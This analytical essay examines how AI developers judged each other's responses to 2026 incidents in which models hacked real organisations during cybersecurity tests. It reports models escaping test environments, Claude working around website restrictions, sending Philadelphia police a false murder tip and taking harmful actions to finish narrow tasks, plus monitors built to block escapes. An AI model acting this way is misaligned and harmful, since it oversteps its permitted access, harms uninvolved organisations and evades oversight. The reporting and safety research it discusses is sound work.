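On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, were still on hold. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety. New safeguards would add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of its training, so the same machines would do about a sixth less of that work.

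A rival would have struggled to tell how much of this was due to the outcry. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its safety framework required a pause at that level, so some of the slowdown might have happened even if the public had never heard about the attack. But OpenAI had a reason to play down the outcry, since a company looks more responsible if it seems to be following its own rules.

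### How Anthropic, Meta and Google responded

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and by the next had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems, in one case as early as April. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, praised OpenAI for its report and encouraged other developers to check their own tests.

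OpenAI's incident clearly changed what Anthropic did, but the review doesn't show what Anthropic expected of OpenAI. Anthropic had learned that tests like its own could go wrong, which was a good reason to check them whatever OpenAI did next. It stopped its tests a week before the public heard about its own incidents. Public anger at Anthropic therefore can't explain the decision to stop, although the reaction to OpenAI might have contributed.

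Anthropic also drew comparisons that favoured itself. It noted that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out, whereas Claude had used an internet connection left open through a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company. It described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). In September, however, a further assessment by Anthropic found two recurring alignment problems in the incidents. Claude tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. If Anthropic's staff believed the July comparison, they may have thought OpenAI had much more to fix than Anthropic did.

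Irregular had tested other companies' models too, and later said it had told the affected developers about the problem in late July. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) reported the Meta incident from unnamed sources, and Meta confirmed it on 5 August. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that the admission came a day after Meta launched its first coding agent. In early August OpenAI also disclosed further incidents during outside tests, including one at Irregular.

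Google waited much longer. It did not confirm until 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May (The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). Google said it hadn't needed to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). It said Gemini had stopped by itself in all three cases.

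| Developer and incident | Developer knew by | Public learned | What came before the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 18–19 July | 21 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack |
| Anthropic, three organisations | 24 July | 30 July | Its own review, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta, one company | Late July | 5 August | Press report |
| Google, three companies | Late July | 18 September | Press report |
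| Anthropic, false police tip | 28 September | 9 October | Its own wider review |

A competitor that expected every developer to admit to incidents promptly would have been right about Anthropic but wrong about Google by about seven weeks, and might not have noticed the mistake during that time. On 6 August Willison (2026), a programmer who kept a public list of these incidents, joked that Gemini needed to catch up with other companies' models at accidentally attacking people. By then Google had known about its own cases for about a week. Willison didn't work for a rival, but staff at OpenAI or Anthropic could easily have read Google's silence the same way.

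### Actions on government websites

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic thought the practical effects were minimal.

In one case, a Claude model testing its skills on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked it as spam. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that Claude sent the tip on 18 July and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Claude agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website, according to The Insider's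 *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

Anthropic's July review covered only cybersecurity tests, so a rival would have been wrong to think it had found all of Anthropic's problems. Meanwhile, Anthropic had tightened its safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new monitor that blocks a model's action and alerts a person if the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets onto the internet. In October, Anthropic went further and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

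The Insider noted that OpenAI had already reported unplanned contact between its own agents and the websites of agencies such as the Census Bureau, which left it in a poor position to criticise Anthropic. The clearest response came from the White House, which said it now required AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models (Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). Because this requirement also applied to Anthropic's competitors, a developer could now expect its rivals to tell victims about an incident without having to judge how much those rivals feared the public.

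The European Commission moved more slowly. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that Commission officials said in late July that both companies had briefed them before going public. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information about how models had reached the internet and breached other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to formally investigate both, possibly starting that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. The EU's AI Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk.

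Bloomberg's report didn't mention any plan to investigate Google or Meta. Developers could conclude that disclosing more makes a company more likely to be investigated, and so expect less openness from each other next time. That conclusion may be wrong, since OpenAI's models did more serious damage than Gemini did. But American state law gives developers little reason to expect more openness. AEI, a Washington think tank, argued that the Hugging Face incident wouldn't have triggered a report under the AI laws of California, Illinois or New York.

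### What the companies expected of each other

In February 2026, before any of these incidents, Karnofsky's view was that a safety policy alone wouldn't significantly slow any leading company and that some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. This is the closest thing to a recorded forecast.

OpenAI's pause in August is a partial test of his first claim. A safety framework helped stop some training, which counts against the claim, but the pause lasted two weeks and product work continued. Whether the pause was "significant" depends largely on how long the biggest training runs stayed on hold.

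There is even less evidence about his second claim. Anthropic didn't visibly take advantage of OpenAI's pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had also paused some training and moved teams to other work until they met security conditions. But Anthropic had its own incidents, and no company would announce that it was exploiting a competitor's trouble.

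Executives' appeals for a joint slowdown give a hint of what they expected of their rivals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in August that it was important to build tools to coordinate such pauses between companies and countries. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was among those who opposed new regulation. If Pachocki and Amodei had thought their rivals would slow down enough without an agreement, they would have had less reason to ask for one. But both were also addressing governments, and an executive who wants rules for everyone has an interest in saying that nobody will hold back alone.

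Staff at rival companies had been blunter the year before. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X, and xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, a day later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for launching it without a safety report, which xAI then published in August. The critics clearly thought xAI should have disclosed more, but they may not have expected it to.

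### Public concern and release decisions

Developers had good reason to think the public was worried. In a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Majorities of both parties said too fast. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one. In a September poll, 73 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

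There is little sign that this concern determined what companies released. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and giving some models to selected partners first, but that neither was stopping. Anthropic had already given Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners first in April. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the same "Critical" rating that contributed to the August pause.

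The polls also don't measure what a developer stands to lose. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and still use it at work every day, much as many Americans disapproved of the Iran war but voted mainly on the cost of living. A rival trying to predict a release date would learn more from cancelled contracts or resignations than from a national poll. According to ETV Bharat, an Anthropic researcher resigned over safety concerns before the company reported a fourth hacking incident. That resignation might have put more direct pressure on the company than the opinions of millions of people who would keep using AI anyway.

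### An experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) provides better evidence about how people respond to a rival's conduct. In the experiment, 338 people recruited online played in pairs. Each played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps, and unsafe choices also earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

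The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 for a tie. But a winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Even a maximum risk of 90 per cent left players strongly tempted to make an occasional unsafe choice. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe earns 9 points from the rounds and 50 from half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who makes one unsafe choice wins the whole prize and earns a total of 110.4 points, but has a 10 per cent risk of losing them all, so the average result is about 99.

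The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that each person's attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. When they looked for other patterns, they found that the opponent's last move mattered most. For a player who had just played safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent.

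The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step of a player's lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). The same estimates imply that players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent were slightly more likely to play unsafe again when they were ahead.

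The experiment doesn't show whether rivals misjudge each other, because the players could see their opponent's last move, points and accumulated risk. AI developers rarely have such good information about each other. The main results also include no measure of what the players expected their opponent to do next.

In the experiment, the risk of a setback applied only at the end of the race, so players couldn't learn from a rival's accident along the way. Anthropic learned from OpenAI's incident that a competitor had been testing its models with inadequate protection. In the experiment, that would have been a reason to take more risks, but Anthropic stopped its own tests. This is only one case, but it suggests that a visible accident can make a rival more careful if it fears having the same one.

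### Intelligence Rising

Wargames about AI might show how teams respond when a rival has an accident. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams played the American and Chinese governments and AI companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop very powerful AI. The review draws on the recollections of the three lead facilitators, who had run almost 200 hours of play.

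The companies usually ended up in a race. They emphasised safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in private decisions. Teams sometimes agreed to slow down, but they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common. Cooperation usually required a government to step in.

A team that believed another company's assurances would have overestimated how much concern about safety restrained that company. The facilitators, who could see what both sides were doing, didn't report whether any teams believed the assurances. Players who were misleading the government themselves might well have assumed that everyone else was too.

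None of the twelve recurring patterns the facilitators listed concerns how companies behaved after a rival's safety incident. The facilitators also found that unexpected crises could sharply change a game. Future organisers could stage the same accident at one company in every session and record what the other teams expected that company to do.

### Three Mile Island

American electricity companies once faced a similar problem. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident hurt other companies besides the plant's owner. Regulators required other reactors from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, to shut down for changes. Joanne Hill and Thomas Schneeweis (1983) found that share prices fell more for electricity companies that relied on nuclear power than for those that did not.

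The industry already had information that might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 a valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators had misread the situation in much the same way. Davis-Besse escaped serious damage, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

In December 1979 the nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams include staff on loan from other companies. It keeps its reports confidential, but the chief executives learn at a private meeting which plants have done badly. Joseph Rees called his history of the organisation *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because each company's future depended on the worst plant in the country. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years but got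 little change until regulators closed the plant in 1987, after finding operators asleep on duty.

The founding of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident is indirect evidence that nuclear executives did not trust every other company to respond adequately. If they had, they would have had little reason to pay for inspections. AI developers could likewise reveal their beliefs about each other by paying for inspections of their rivals or declining to.

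Some of this applies to AI. Irregular's faulty test environments affected four competing developers, much as a weakness in one manufacturer's design affected several electricity companies. Irregular told all four, so news of the fault spread further than the lesson of Davis-Besse had. An inspector who saw every developer's safeguards could also correct false beliefs about them, even if the reports stayed confidential.

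But most American electricity companies in 1979 were local monopolies. A company in Ohio couldn't win Pennsylvania's customers by keeping its reactors running, whereas Birch can win Alder's. Suppose an accident at Alder would cost Birch 3 through new regulation and public distrust but bring it 5 in new business, leaving it 2 ahead. The Ohio company would lose the same 3 with no new business to offset it. Inspections that cut the chance of an accident by 20 percentage points would be worth 0.6 to the Ohio company, while Birch would have a financial reason to hope for the accident.

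INPO also had the backing of a regulator that could close plants. Peach Bottom suggests that pressure from other companies was too weak without that backing. The Commission's fines and the White House's notification rule might put similar regulatory pressure on AI developers, but neither gives them access to a rival's safeguards.

### The evidence that is missing

The best evidence would be forecasts that companies wrote for their own use. AI developers have reasons to predict when competitors will release new models, and some probably revised those predictions after 21 July. A memo from that week estimating how long OpenAI would be delayed, and why, would be better evidence than all the public statements since. Such documents could come out in a lawsuit, as executives' private messages did in Musk's case against OpenAI. Companies also sometimes give outsiders access to internal information.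 In its investigation of Anthropic's incidents, METR, an independent evaluator, can see transcripts and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. However, the agreement covers how Claude behaved, not what Anthropic thought of OpenAI.

Researchers could also survey staff at several developers within days of an incident. They would ask each person how long the affected company will delay its next release, and how long it would have delayed it if the incident had stayed secret. The difference would show how much influence the person thinks the public has. Staff at the affected company would answer the same questions about themselves, as in the paired ratings for wargames. An outside body would have to collect the answers and hold them back for a while, because competitors that exchange predictions about release dates could face action from antitrust authorities.

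*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition between AI developers within five years at about 17 per cent on average. But the experts were judging the whole industry and did not have to predict a rival's next move.

Some useful survey questions can be answered with just a date. On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report on the Hugging Face incident without saying when it would appear. It published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If 50 people at Anthropic, Google and Meta had been asked that July when they expected the report, and most had said October, we would know that OpenAI disclosed sooner than most of them expected. A single case could not show a general tendency, and the incidents at Irregular would together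 count as little more than one case because they had the same cause.
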